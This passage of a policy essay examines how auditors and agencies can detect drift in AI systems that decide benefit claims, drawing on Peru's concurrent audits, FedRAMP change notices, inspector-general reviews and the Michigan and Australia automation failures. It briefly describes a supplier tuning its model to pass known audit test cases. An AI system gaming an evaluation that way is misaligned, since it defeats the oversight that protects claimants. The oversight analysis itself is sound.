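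1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

With 150 old claims, the chance is about 95 percent. The replay might take minutes, so the agency could discover the fault before installing the new version. A rarer fault, affecting one claim in a thousand, would need about 3,000 old claims for the same chance. Software can still replay that many easily, but the staff who have to examine the differences would have a lot of work.

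AI models can also give different answers to the same case on different runs, so the auditor should first run the old version twice to see how often its decisions change. If 1 percent change between runs, then one or two changes among 150 claims with the new version would be weak evidence of a real difference. Leases that failed on every run would be much stronger evidence.

Replaying old cases does not catch a fault that was already there, so Australia's system would have passed this test. Someone therefore has to write new cases whenever the law changes, such as one in which a person has no reasonable excuse but should keep their payment.

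As part of its own monitoring, the agency should run these tests before it installs a change. The auditor should keep a separate set of cases that the agency and its suppliers have never seen, since a supplier that knew the cases could adjust its model to pass them. The auditor should also run these cases whenever the configuration changes, as some security reviews already do. In 2015 the Institute of Internal Auditors suggested checking automated controls in step with the regular software release cycle, because changes to them "tend to be infrequent". That schedule doesn't suit an agency that can replace its chatbot's model over a weekend.

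Reversal rates reveal errors that the test cases miss, because they come from real decisions. Appeals produce them slowly, as Michigan's backlog showed, so the agency could instead have experienced staff reexamine 100 randomly chosen refusals a week. Suppose 5 percent of refusals are normally wrong, and the agency sets an alarm for 11 or more errors in the 100. If the error rate stayed at 5 percent, the alarm would go off by chance about once in 87 weeks. If a new model raised the rate to 15 percent, the alarm would have about a 90 percent chance of going off in the first full week. The agency could then have discovered the misread leases after about 700 wrongful refusals instead of 7,800.

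At half an hour per case, the reexamination would take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Finding auditors who can run the technical tests may be harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) notes that less than 1 percent of US graduates specializing in AI chose government jobs. Even so, some national audit offices have begun to audit algorithmic systems, and the tests described here mostly require good records and people who know the benefit rules.

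If the agency has also kept the documents behind each decision, it can find and reopen every refusal that involved the lease, including those that people never appealed.

The auditor would also need the official's written reason for approving each new version, to tell drift from a change of policy. If the official gave speed as the only reason, the agency can restore the old version the same day.

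## Peru's audits of public works while they are being built

Peru has tried frequent auditing on a far larger scale than AT&T did, using people instead of software. Its national audit office, the Contraloría General de la República, sends teams to check public works during construction, a practice it calls concurrent control. The office completed more than 16,000 of these audits in 2024. Both the office and an independent research institute have studied the audits' effects, and their results partly conflict.

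For years the Contraloría mostly audited projects after they were finished, when it could penalize officials but no longer improve the work. It piloted concurrent control in 2017, during reconstruction after El Niño floods, and used it again for the 2019 Pan American Games.

### From milestone to warning

Since 2023, public investments of more than 5 million soles (about $1.3 million) have qualified for audits during construction, according to *Reforma del control concurrente para una inversión pública más eficiente* (Cruzado, León and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Instituto de Estudios Peruanos in Lima. The threshold was previously 10 million soles. The Contraloría selects which qualifying projects to audit.

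Auditors visit at "control milestones". Contraloría's *Anexo N° 1*, the glossary to its audit rules, defines these as occasions that cover one or more activities in an ongoing process, which the auditors choose for their relevance. A milestone might be awarding the contract or laying the foundations. The standard method calls for four reports per project. For each milestone, the team has up to two working days to plan and up to five to do the checks.

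If the auditors find a problem that the agency can still prevent or correct, they report an "adverse situation", meaning facts that affect, or could affect, the progress, result or goals of the work. The report must describe the facts, name the rule or contract term they conflict with, and explain the consequence. For example, auditors might find that a contractor is fitting narrower water pipes in a hospital than the plans require. If no authorised official approved the change, it is drift, and the auditors can report it before the builders close the walls.

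Contraloría sends the report to the head of the agency. In its standard cover letter, *Anexo N° 12*, it asks the agency to describe, within five working days, what it has done. Cruzado and colleagues put the time for completing corrections at 45 days. If the auditors write their report quickly, the agency could fix the pipes about two months after the team started planning its visit. By comparison, GAO took 13 months to publish its audit of the DOGE team at the Treasury.

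The pipes may have been wrong for some time before the visit, however. With four evenly spaced visits in 24 months, the next visit comes an average of three months after a fault occurs. Eight visits would cut that to six weeks, but the agency would have to prepare for twice as many.

It is unclear whether the manager must act on a warning. A 2022 law made concurrent control binding, and a presentation from Peru's Congress adds that everyone involved is liable if the work suffers as a result. But *Control Concurrente en la Inversión Pública*, the full version of a study by Cruzado, León and colleagues, describes the reports as non-binding and says an agency that ignores one faces no immediate penalty. The process usually ends when the agency receives the report, and auditors follow up only in some cases.

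### The agency pays for its own audit

The agency that builds a project transfers a percentage of the project's cost to the Contraloría. The rate was initially up to 2 percent. The government cut it to 0.5 percent in 2024, and it has been up to 0.6 percent since 2025. On a S/20 million road, the maximum charge has fallen from S/400,000 to S/120,000. For projects already under construction when the lower threshold took effect in 2023, the finance ministry's guide *FAQ Control Concurrente* told agencies to add the charge to the project's costs.

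This arrangement protects the auditors from politicians who might cut their budget in revenge for an awkward report. It also gives the Contraloría a financial reason to audit more and larger projects, whether or not those projects need it. For a time, the 2024 budget law also let the office spend the transfers on other kinds of audit, legal action and general running costs.

### The audit office's own study

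In June 2024 the Contraloría presented a study of investments from 2018 to August 2023. According to La Cámara's *Roberto De La Tore*, the study found that concurrent control had covered about 1,900 projects, saved S/3,829 million in total and raised financial progress by 29.2 percentage points. Financial progress is the share of a project's latest estimated cost that the agency has already spent. It is an imperfect measure of construction because an agency can spend quickly on a badly built school.

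The savings depend on an estimate of what the projects would otherwise have cost. The study put the average saving at S/2 million per project, and the total of S/3,800 million appears to be that average multiplied by 1,900 projects. Any bias in the average would therefore carry over in full to the total.

In *Assessing the Impact of SAI Peru's Concurrent Control Model*, an INTOSAI Journal article for national audit offices, Peru's Contraloría reported that costs fell by 5.5 percent a year on average for audited projects and rose by 6 percent a year for the others. The difference between them depends on the comparison group, which the Contraloría described only as investments with no control service of any kind. It concluded that this type of control "works" and called it one of its main exports.

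But the audited projects probably differed from the unaudited ones from the start. In the data that Cruzado and colleagues later assembled, audited projects cost on average 3.6 to 5.3 times as much, depending on the level of government. Large projects may also have better engineers and more political attention.

The timing of the visits could create an even larger bias. Auditors visit work that is under way, so a project that stalls before construction starts may never get a visit and so count as unaudited. If every project that starts reaches 70 percent financial progress, audited or not, and 40 of 100 unaudited projects never start, the unaudited group would average 42 percent. The audited group would be 28 points ahead even though the audits had no effect. The Contraloría may have adjusted for some of these differences, since it called its study an impact evaluation. A 29-point gap is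 still weak evidence that the audits worked unless the comparison projects had also started construction.

### The 2026 study

Cruzado and colleagues began with 257,595 projects and kept the 71,245 with usable records. Of these, 3,863 had at least one concurrent control report. They compared the audited projects with unaudited ones that were similar in observable ways, such as sector, region, contract type and the agency's past record of spending its budget. For projects above S/10.5 million (about $2.7 million), they found these differences.

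| Level of government | Financial progress of audited projects | Extra cost growth since approval |
|---|---|---|
| National | 8 points higher | S/19.9 million |
| Regional | 27 points higher | S/16.4 million |
| Local | 38 points higher | S/5.6 million |

The results broadly agree with the Contraloría's on progress but contradict them on cost. The audit charge explains little of the increase. Even at the old rate of 2 percent, only a project of about S/280 million would incur a charge of S/5.6 million, and that is some 20 times the average for an audited local project. Costs may be higher because projects that are further along have had more time to run into bad soil and rising prices, while a project that never started keeps its old estimate. Auditors may also have made some projects more expensive by insisting on drainage that the plans had left out, which would be a worthwhile expense.

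The researchers warned that their results do not establish cause and effect, because audited projects may differ in ways the data do not record. They do not list the construction start date among their matching variables, so the bias from stalled projects could affect this study too. A better test would compare projects just above the S/5 million threshold with projects just below it, since the two groups should be similar except that only the first qualifies for an audit. Even this comparison could be biased if managers kept their estimates at S/4.9 million to avoid the auditors.

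Cruzado and colleagues treat S/10.5 million as the threshold below which they found no statistically meaningful effect from audits. But in their detailed results for local governments, audited projects below that size were 23 to 43 points further along than similar unaudited ones. In three of the four smaller size groups, the audited and unaudited local projects were similar enough to pass the study's own test of a fair comparison, while most of the mid-sized groups at other levels of government failed it. If the local results are real, limiting audits to large projects could end audits in towns where they help.

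Neither study can replace a final audit. Crónica Viva's *Contraloría* (2026) reports on a performance audit of 32 works from the reconstruction program in which Peru first tried concurrent control. Their combined cost rose from S/843 million to S/2,029 million, and they took more than four times as long as planned. The article does not say whether auditors had visited these works during construction, so the overruns can't show how well concurrent control works. The Contraloría's findings became public in July 2026, about seven months after the books closed, and only an audit at that stage could have given the final cost.

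### From 224 audits a year to 16,000

Concurrent control grew much faster than the agencies' ability to respond to it.

| Year | Audits completed | Auditors' hours | Hours per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 224 | 8,503 | 38 |
| 2023 | 8,082 | 255,880 | 32 |
| 2024 | 16,093 | 780,537 | 49 |

The Contraloría designed the method for large, complex works. When the threshold fell to S/5 million, auditors began covering much smaller projects, often run by local governments with few engineers. An audit in 2024 took about 49 hours of staff time, which is little time to assess whether a bridge is sound.

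Officials whom Cruzado and colleagues interviewed thought the Contraloría had come to measure its productivity by the number of reports. The office does seem to count them. In its account of 2022, it compared 13,586 audits and other checks under its COVID-19 plan, finished or in progress, with a target of 4,503.

Regional and local officials said that in some agencies up to a third of the technical staff did nothing but answer the auditors' requests and comments. If progress on a project depended entirely on that team, losing a third of it would stretch a 12-month job to 18 months. This is a worst case, since progress also depends on contractors and deliveries. The officials had reasons to dislike being audited, and in the spending data, audited projects were further along than unaudited ones. The officials' account and the data could both be right if auditors tend to visit projects that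 are already moving and then slow them down a little.

The officials' complaints about timing are more serious for a system meant to give early warning. They said most reports came after the milestone, when builders could no longer make changes without delay or extra cost. Many auditors lacked experience with the kind of project they were checking, and they recorded minor breaches that posed no real risk. The Contraloría did not meet regularly with agencies to settle such points. Sometimes its own team and the agency's internal audit office ran concurrent audits of the same works.

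Cruzado and colleagues write that a "high rate" of reports go unanswered, but they give no percentage. This is the most important missing number, because an early warning has no effect if nobody acts on it. An agency might also have fixed a problem without replying, or replied without fixing it. The 2022 law requires the Contraloría to report to Congress each year on the savings, responsibilities and sanctions that result from concurrent control. These annual reports could also include the share of warnings that led to a correction and the median time corrections took.

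A small shortage of staff can cancel the benefit of fast reports. Suppose a town's works office can deal properly with 10 warnings a month and receives 12. After a year it is 24 warnings behind, and if it takes them in order, a new one waits about ten weeks before anyone starts on it. The office would do better with another engineer, or with fewer warnings about minor matters. More auditors would lengthen the wait by issuing more warnings.

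### Three ways to change the system

Cruzado and colleagues considered keeping the present system, reforming it, or funding concurrent control from the Contraloría's ordinary budget instead of transfers from agencies. They expected the last option to reduce audits to around 200 a year, roughly the number at the start.

Cruzado, León and colleagues (2026) chose to reform the audits. Auditors would concentrate on complex projects, considering technical difficulty, risk and the agency's capacity as well as cost, and would begin work at the start of each milestone instead of after it. Before issuing a formal report, they would send the agency a preliminary list of problems so that it could clear up misunderstandings and fix small faults. Simpler projects would get lighter checks. A formula that reflects each project's complexity would replace the fixed charge. *Del control que frena al control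 que acelera*, a short summary, gives a timetable of one to five years.

The preliminary list seems the most useful of these changes, though it adds a step to a process that is already late. Agencies could settle minor points by phone in a day. A manager might also use the extra round to stall, but a short fixed deadline would limit that.

The Contraloría does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. It has been developing another early check, a "preventive control" for stalled works. In November 2026 its head, César Aguilar, told a congressional committee that 2,237 public works had stalled nationwide, according to Crónica Viva's *Contraloría detecta 1508 obras públicas paralizadas en puntos críticos ante El Niño* (2026). Gestión's *Contraloría pide S/ 163 millones adicionales para recuperar capacidad operativa en 2027* (2026) reports that the office has S/988.7 million for 2027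 and plans 30,600 audits and other checks. It has asked Congress for a further S/163.4 million to recover part of its lost capacity.

### Buildings and software

The problem of capacity applies to AI-run agencies too. Automated tests can run on an agency's logs without taking up its engineers' time, so they should be less of a burden than Peru's requests for documents. But someone still has to investigate each alarm. The weekly check of refused claims described earlier would give a false alarm about once in 87 weeks. An agency with 50 such checks, for different offices or kinds of claim, would get a false alarm about every 12 days, besides the real ones.

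Peru's deadlines would be far too slow for software that decides claims. Forty-five days is a short time in a two-year building project, but the agency that misread leases would wrongly refuse another 4,500 claims in that period. The agency can restore its old model in a day, though, while a builder may have to break up concrete to fix a mistake. Software managers therefore have less reason to wait for complete proof before acting on a warning, since they can investigate with the old model running and reinstall the new one if the auditors were wrong.

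The evidence on speed and cost carries over less well to benefits agencies, because auditors cannot tell from spending data whether a benefits system applies the law correctly. But it is easier to measure whether auditing helps a benefits agency than a road project, because the agency handles thousands of similar claims that an auditor can sample or run again. The agency could adapt the randomized trial suggested for the pandemic committee's fraud engine by sending prompt warnings to only half of its offices.

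Peru's cost threshold would also be a poor way to choose which software to audit. A S/5 million road is probably more important than a S/50,000 footpath, but a model that costs an agency $1, or comes free in an update, may decide every claim the agency receives. It would be better to choose systems by how many people's cases they decide and what those people could lose.

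## Security reviews triggered by changes instead of the calendar

Peru's auditors time their visits by the stages of a building project. The officials who secure the US government's computers must decide when to review software, which can change at any hour. They first scheduled reviews by the calendar and have moved toward frequent automated checks, with extra steps when a supplier changes something important. Their rules already cover some changes of AI model.

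### From three-year renewals to continuous monitoring

Before a federal agency starts using a computer system, a senior official must accept its security risks in writing, a decision called an authorization to operate. OMB long required agencies to renew it at least every three years, or sooner after a significant change. If nobody reported a change, an official could rely on a description of the system that was almost three years old.

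OMB has since moved agencies toward continuous monitoring. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* quotes OMB's definition, which begins with "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security". As in auditing, "monitoring" here means that agencies and their suppliers test their own systems.

The government's main tool for this is the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2012. Software on an agency's network lists the devices and programs it finds, compares their settings with federal or agency benchmarks, and sends the results to the agency's dashboard, which feeds a government-wide one. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) reports an estimated program cost of about $10 billion through 2031.

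Of the 23 large civilian agencies that GAO surveyed, 22 said the program helped reduce their exposure to known weaknesses. But officials at seven agencies told GAO that poor data hindered automated reporting and that staff had to correct errors by hand. At 21 agencies, the tools for network security and data protection were not yet fully in place.

GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020), an earlier audit, examined the data of three agencies more closely. GAO found that at one of them, the tools gave about 40 percent of the hardware two or more identifiers. That would inflate the agency's inventory by at least 40 percent and make an unknown device hard to spot among the duplicates. By May 2025, the Indian Health Service, another of the three, had not finished two of the three fixes GAO had recommended in August 2020. One of the unfinished fixes was to compare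 its settings with federal benchmarks, which is a large part of the program's purpose.

The program also suits an agency's own machines better than rented ones. In 2025 GAO was still asking for updated guidance on tracking cloud services, through which agencies get many of their AI models. A separate program, FedRAMP, reviews the security of those services.

### FedRAMP's weekly checks

FedRAMP, part of GSA, certifies cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole security review. Under its older method, Rev5, a supplier describes its safeguards in a plan that often exceeds 800 pages, and an outside assessor checks those safeguards. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a redesign called 20x, which relies more on measurements and less on documents. A single rulebook has covered both methods since 24 June 2026.

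Suppliers under 20x have to demonstrate a list of results called Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP's guide for suppliers, *Key Security Indicators* (2026), requires them, for example, to log and monitor changes to the service, review its settings for unintended changes, and use cryptographic methods to check that nobody has tampered with it. The last requirement uses the same idea as the hashes that an auditor could use to detect a new AI model. Suppliers choose most of the measurements themselves. FedRAMP says in the guide that it is "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects because services differ so much.

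The intervals below come from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) and *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). The classes run from A (least assurance) to D (most).

| Certification | Supplier checks machines and software | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 20x Class A | Every month (advised) | Every year (optional) |
| 20x Class B | Every 7 days | Every year |
| 20x Class C | Every 3 days | Every year |
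| Rev5 Class B | Every month (advised) | Every year |
| Rev5 Classes C and D | Every month | Every year |

The supplier's intervals become binding on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Policies, staff and other things that don't run on computers need a check every three months. A Rev5 assessor may still use the old three-year cycle to cover the full set of controls, although FedRAMP prefers that assessors cover them all every year.

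FedRAMP acknowledges that these reviews are not continuous in the ordinary sense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that FedRAMP criticized the old "continuous monitoring" as effectively periodic scanning and renamed it "ongoing certification". In its definitions, FedRAMP (2026) prefers "persistently" for work that recurs often but with gaps, and mentions the "historical misuse" of "continuous" in federal policy.

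A new fault would go undetected for an average of a day and a half in a Class C service and three and a half days in a Class B service, compared with six months under a yearly assessment alone. These figures hold only if the check can recognize the fault.

### Four classes of change

Suppliers also have duties when they change a service in a way likely to affect its security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides these changes into four classes.

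| Class | Example | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and regular code improvements | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that uses agency data in a new way, such as through an outside company | 30 and 10 business days before starting, 5 after finishing and 5 after verification |
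| Certification class change | Moving the whole service from Class B to Class C | New assessment instead of a notice |

The notices go to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service. They must give the reason for the change, its effect on customers, and the name and title of the person who approved it. The supplier usually doesn't need permission. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier version of the rules, said the process was meant to let suppliers make most significant changes without advance government approval. In an emergency, a supplier can make even a transformative change first and send the paperwork afterward. That is reasonable for security, since a supplier waiting for approval might have to leave a known vulnerability unfixed.

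New 20x certifications have required compliance with the notice rules since 4 July 2026. The rules will apply to existing certifications from 1 January 2027, again with grace periods.

### A new model behind the eligibility assistant

Suppose the agency in the earlier example rents its eligibility assistant as a certified cloud service. On Monday, 1 March 2027, the vendor starts and finishes replacing the model behind it. As before, the new model misreads leases, so the agency refuses a hundred valid claims a day.

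The change would most likely be adaptive if the new model ran inside the same certified service. FedRAMP's example covers adding models rather than replacing them, but FedRAMP also counts many like-for-like component replacements as adaptive. The change would probably be transformative if another company owned the new model and processed applicants' documents on its own servers. A vendor that updates its model every two weeks might call this update routine.

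| Vendor's classification | First notice due by | Days from the change | Valid claims refused by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 14 January | −46 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 15 March | 14 | 1,400 |
| Routine recurring | No notice | – | – |

If the change were classed as transformative, the agency would have more than six weeks to ask for access to the new model and try it on old claims. If it were adaptive, the agency could run the same test when the notice arrived and find the fault in mid-March, much sooner than the supervisor who took 78 days to notice the pattern in appeals. If it were routine, the agency would again have to wait for the supervisor to notice. The fault and the harm to applicants are the same in all three cases, but the class depends on what happens to the agency's data and how much the vendor's security arrangements have to change.

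The agency's IG would not automatically receive any of these notices, and neither would Congress or the applicants. But FedRAMP's definitions allow a supplier to include other parties by agreement, so the agency could name its IG as a recipient in the contract. Suppliers must also provide the notices in JSON, which software can read. An IG could collect them from every supplier and build a dated list of announced model changes, which the yearly AI inventory cannot provide. This would cost very little, but someone would still have to read the list.

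The inspector general should save copies of suppliers' notices, because suppliers have to keep past notices available for only 12 months. An office that audits a program once every five years would usually start its audit after the notices were no longer available.

### Changes that trigger nothing

A vendor can also alter the assistant's decisions without changing the model. Suppose the vendor edits the written instructions so that the assistant rejects any lease more than a year old. The edit exposes no data and creates no security vulnerability, so the vendor could reasonably conclude that it isn't a significant change. The vendor's log should record the edit, but the notice rules don't require the vendor to send that entry to the agency.

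The notice rules bind the supplier, not its customers, so they do not apply when an agency's own staff edit the instructions. They also do not apply when an agency picks a different model offered by a certified service, as the State Department may have done with StateChat.

Drift also fails to trigger a review when nobody has reconfigured the system. If landlords adopt a new lease form that the model can't read, the software is still exactly what the assessor approved, so every security check will pass. The system behind Australia's unlawful cancellations would have passed for the same reason. FedRAMP wouldn't count the new lease form as drift, because it defines drift as changes to a system's resources that take it away from its "intended and assessed state".

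FedRAMP's definitions distinguish a factual record of a system's state from anything a generative model produces, and model output cannot substitute for the record. An AI agent's own summary of what it did would therefore not count as a log.

### Two IG offices on AI

A review of changes needs an approved starting point to compare them with, which most AI systems at the Department of Agriculture lacked. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) examined the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory. It found that 73 had gone into operation without an authorization and were missing from the database the department uses to track its systems. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in that database.

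The inspectors also asked for the department's assessments of eight uses that looked potentially high-impact. The department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The inspectors concluded that it had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. The finding concerns missing safeguards, and some of the 73 may be harmless. But Rojas, an IT manager there, wanted AI tools to work without a human in the loop, which would be risky for systems the department has not even recorded.

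USDA OIG could not verify that the inventory was complete, because it relied entirely on staff reporting their own systems once a year. The office recommended updating the list continually. The department agreed to all four recommendations. It planned to have a checklist for identifying technology purchases that involve AI by 30 June 2026, and a process for reviewing already authorized systems when someone adds AI to them by 31 December. The second step seems more important, since AI can arrive in a free update, which a purchase checklist would miss.

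The inspection had its own delay. Fieldwork began in July 2025 and the report, dated 12 May 2026, describes the 2024 list, although the department had by then collected entries for the next one. The delay did little harm to these findings, because gaps in authorization tend to persist.

Bill English, chief information officer and chief AI officer at the GSA inspector general's office, has argued that yearly reviews are too slow for AI. At a conference in July 2026, he called for a shift from static assessment to "a continuous risk literacy" because AI systems can change within weeks, MeriTalk reported. He said he was not calling for an end to the yearly assessments, but that agencies relying on them alone were "in trouble".

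English wanted agencies to move quickly where the risk is low and more cautiously where AI affects citizens. *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that he also thought executives and ordinary employees should share responsibility with security teams. His remarks were conference advice, not an audit finding, and neither report of them mentions a particular interval or test. FedRAMP's rules are more useful on that point. Agriculture's experience also suggests that many agencies may need to complete one assessment before they try to assess continuously.

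### Secure but wrong

These schemes test only security, which limits their use for AI-run agencies. A service can keep every file encrypted and block every intruder while still refusing valid claims. Michigan's fraud software could presumably have met every FedRAMP indicator while it accused innocent people. This is no criticism of FedRAMP, which was not set up to judge whether an agency follows its benefits law, but an agency should not treat a certificate as evidence that its decisions are lawful.

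An agency could still borrow the method by making the test claims described earlier an indicator of its own and running them every three days. If the claims included the misread lease, the agency would discover the fault of 1 March by 4 March, after at most 300 wrongful refusals. Two FedRAMP rules are also worth copying. A supplier must treat a failure in its checking process as a vulnerability and fix it, so a test cannot stop running unnoticed. An out-of-date statement in the supplier's security record also counts as a vulnerability. Australia's employment department could have applied a similar rule to software that no longer matched the statute, although someone would still have had to compare the two.

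The second objection, that the vendor classifies its own changes, is harder to answer. Continuous auditing has the same independence problem, and here the vendor has a commercial reason to label a change adaptive, which causes no delay, instead of transformative, the higher class, which delays it by at least 30 business days.

FedRAMP requires suppliers to record how they evaluated each potential significant change and to show those records on request. It can make a supplier with a poor track record wait longer or seek approval in advance. The yearly assessor could also test a sample of the changes a supplier labeled routine. If a tenth of them were mislabeled, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled change. But the test could come a year after the change, and in the meantime the agency would have no notice to question, because routine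 changes don't produce one.

For AI that decides claims, a better contract would require the vendor to give advance notice of every new model version and edited instruction, which would leave the vendor much less to classify. The agency would receive many more notices, most of them about trivial edits, so it would need to run its test claims automatically each time one arrived. Requiring government approval for every change would be a poor solution because it would delay security fixes and the vendor usually understands its system best.

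## The cases compared

The table covers the dated cases from the Treasury, the General Services Administration (GSA), Michigan and Australia. The numbers in brackets are days from the change date. "Correction" means the conduct stopped, even if the agency still owed people money.

| Conduct | Change | Detection | Publication | Correction | Who noticed first | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
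| Treasury mistakenly lets an employee alter payment data | 31 January 2025 | 1 February 2025 (1) | 11 February 2025 (11) | 1 February 2025 (1) | Bureau staff | Staff reset the permission |
| Treasury employee emails payment data without approval | 30 January 2025 | 6 February 2025 or later (7 or more) | March 2025 (30–60) | None possible | Staff examining the laptop | A single act; the employee resigned |
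| Treasury collects no debts from international payments | Early 2004 | By March 2026 (about 8,100) | 8 June 2026 (about 8,100) | Still open | Unclear; auditors reported it | Nothing yet |
| GSA removes Claude | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 (0) | 26 March 2026 (27) | 3 April 2026 (35) | Anthropic | A court injunction |
| Michigan's software makes false fraud findings | 1 October 2013 | By April 2015 (547–576) | 5 February 2016 (857) | 7 August 2015 (675) | Claimants' lawyers, and reportedly some staff | The agency, facing a lawsuit and press coverage |
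| Australia's software cancels benefits unlawfully | 8 April 2022 | September 2023 (511–540) | 28 November 2024 (965) | 4 July 2024 (818) | Outside lawyers | The department, after draft legal advice |

Some of these dates depend on the source chosen. Government Technology reported that Michigan's software ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, but *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024) says the class action settlement covers decisions up to 31 August. For the mistaken permission at the Treasury, the publication date is that of *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025), a sworn court statement by a bureau official. GAO's report on the same event came 452 days after the change.

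Compensation took much longer than stopping the conduct. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) dates the settlement's final approval to 29 January 2024, 3,772 days after the software's launch.

The table also leaves out faults that nobody has found, so drift in general probably takes longer to detect than it did in these cases.

### The argument against late records

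The argument that late records cannot redirect an AI-run agency rests on three claims: the agency can change faster than outsiders observe it, unobserved changes can do lasting harm, and the agency does not correct its conduct until an official finding appears. If all three are true, an audit can describe what went wrong but comes too late to stop it.

Agencies can change their AI systems as quickly as claimed. The State Department replaced the model behind its chatbot within three days, and a yearly list would usually miss a configuration that lasted a few weeks. But the changes that took days became public almost at once or did no known harm to the public, while the faults in Michigan and Australia lasted about two years each. None of these cases combines rapid change, secrecy and harm to the public. Such a case would also be the least likely to have a known date to include in a table,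 so its absence is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

Michigan and Australia support the claim about harm. Michigan later reversed about 34,200 findings that its software had made alone, or about 51 for each day the software worked alone. At that pace, it made about 5,000 of them between the end of April 2015, when claimants had already sued, and 7 August. The state could refund the money, but people had already gone years without it.

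Most of the delay in both cases came before detection. If the lawsuit marks detection in Michigan, at least 81 percent of the 675 days had passed by then. In Australia, at least 62 percent of the 818 days had passed before detection. Faster publication would have helped much less than earlier detection in these two cases, whereas most of the damage from the misread leases in the earlier example came after a supervisor had noticed them.

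The claim about correction does not fit the table. Four of the six kinds of conduct were ongoing and have since stopped. Three of those stopped before the first official publication, by 10 days at the Treasury, 182 days in Michigan and 147 days in Australia. In the fourth case, at GSA, the official finding was the court order that made the agency restore Claude.

An audit can also affect an agency before it is published. According to a 2016 news report archived in the AI Incident Database, Michigan's human review began in the run-up to the auditors' report, although a lawsuit against the agency may also have prompted it.

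Official findings were more useful for repayment. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the results of Michigan's initial review came out 16 months after the automated decisions had stopped, but that Representative Levin used them to demand a review of every case.

The argument fails as stated because these agencies did not wait for official findings. Its conclusion could still be right for an agency where nobody else can notice a fault and stop it. How likely that is depends on what else audits do and on whether the faster ways of catching faults still work after automation.

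### Deterrence

An audit that comes too late to stop one official from misusing money may still deter others later. The best evidence is from Brazil, where in 2003 the federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money over the previous few years. By early 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which were picked more than once.

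*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared the corruption that auditors found in municipalities that had been audited before with what they found in municipalities that had not. Because a lottery had chosen which places to audit, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action over corruption 20 percent more likely. Using a model of how politicians respond to audits, the economists attributed most of the reduction to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

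An 8 percent reduction is modest, but it is evidence that audits of past spending can improve later conduct. How much of that effect would carry over to an AI-run agency is less clear. The Brazilian politicians knew when they were stealing, whereas drift happens without anyone in authority deciding on it, and the software that carries it out does not fear prosecution.

Deterrence can still work on the people who choose, supply and approve the software. An official who expects an audit may insist on testing a new model against old claims before installing it. Agencies therefore have a reason to record who approved each version. But the official may expect to leave before the auditors arrive. The DOGE employee at the Treasury had been gone for 446 days when GAO published its report.

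A vendor may be easier to deter, because it usually wants to keep the contract. Suppose a vendor saves $50,000 by skipping the tests on a new model and has a one-in-five chance of being caught by an audit before the contract ends. The vendor comes out ahead on average unless the penalty is more than $250,000. If the average audit comes after the contract ends, which could easily happen when auditors choose programs at random, the agency would need a contract that lets it recover money afterward.

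### Slow faults and hasty corrections

Late audits can also catch faults that persist. The Treasury's failure to collect debts from international payments had lasted 22 years when Treasury OIG reported it. In the same audit, OIG staff could see payees' details for 18 groups of domestic payments, and four included clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. They then asked the bureau to search two months of payments, and it found more than 560,000 with invalid numbers, worth about $23 billion, nearly all from the tax agency. The bureau could not check whether the recipients owed the government money, though the payments were not necessarily wrong.

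Finding an old fault does not guarantee a prompt correction. The bureau agreed that it should check international payments for debts, but said it did not yet have the technical means, partly because foreign currencies are hard to value.

An AI-run agency could also develop faults slowly. Suppose small edits to its instructions lower the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points a month. A manager who compared each month with the last would see only ordinary variation, but after five years the rate would have fallen by 12 points. An auditor who compared current decisions with the law, or with decisions from five years earlier, would be much more likely to notice. More frequent audits would find some of these faults sooner but would take more staff time, a burden Peru's agencies complained about.

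Slow procedures also protect against hasty decisions by the people in charge. The order to stop using Claude reached agencies within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The court also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Although a waiting period would have delayed the change, it might have kept the government from acting unlawfully.

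Judges disagree on how far to apply this to national security, as the split appeals court decision on Anthropic showed. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the decision leaves US businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Another reason for patience is that records made quickly can be wrong. Gioeli, then a deputy commissioner at the Treasury bureau, swore on 11 February 2025 that staff discovered the mistaken permission on the morning of 6 February. By that account, the employee had already logged in, under supervision, with permission to alter payment data. GAO and the Treasury's IG later dated the correction to 1 February, four days before the employee's first login.

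The table uses GAO's dates, which are probably right because they come from the account's logs. If the sworn statement is right instead, detection and correction each took six days. Both versions agree that the employee altered nothing, and the statement did warn that the bureau was still reviewing the logs. Having an official statement within two weeks was useful, but it took a 13-month audit to show that an important detail in it was doubtful.

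### Who notices first

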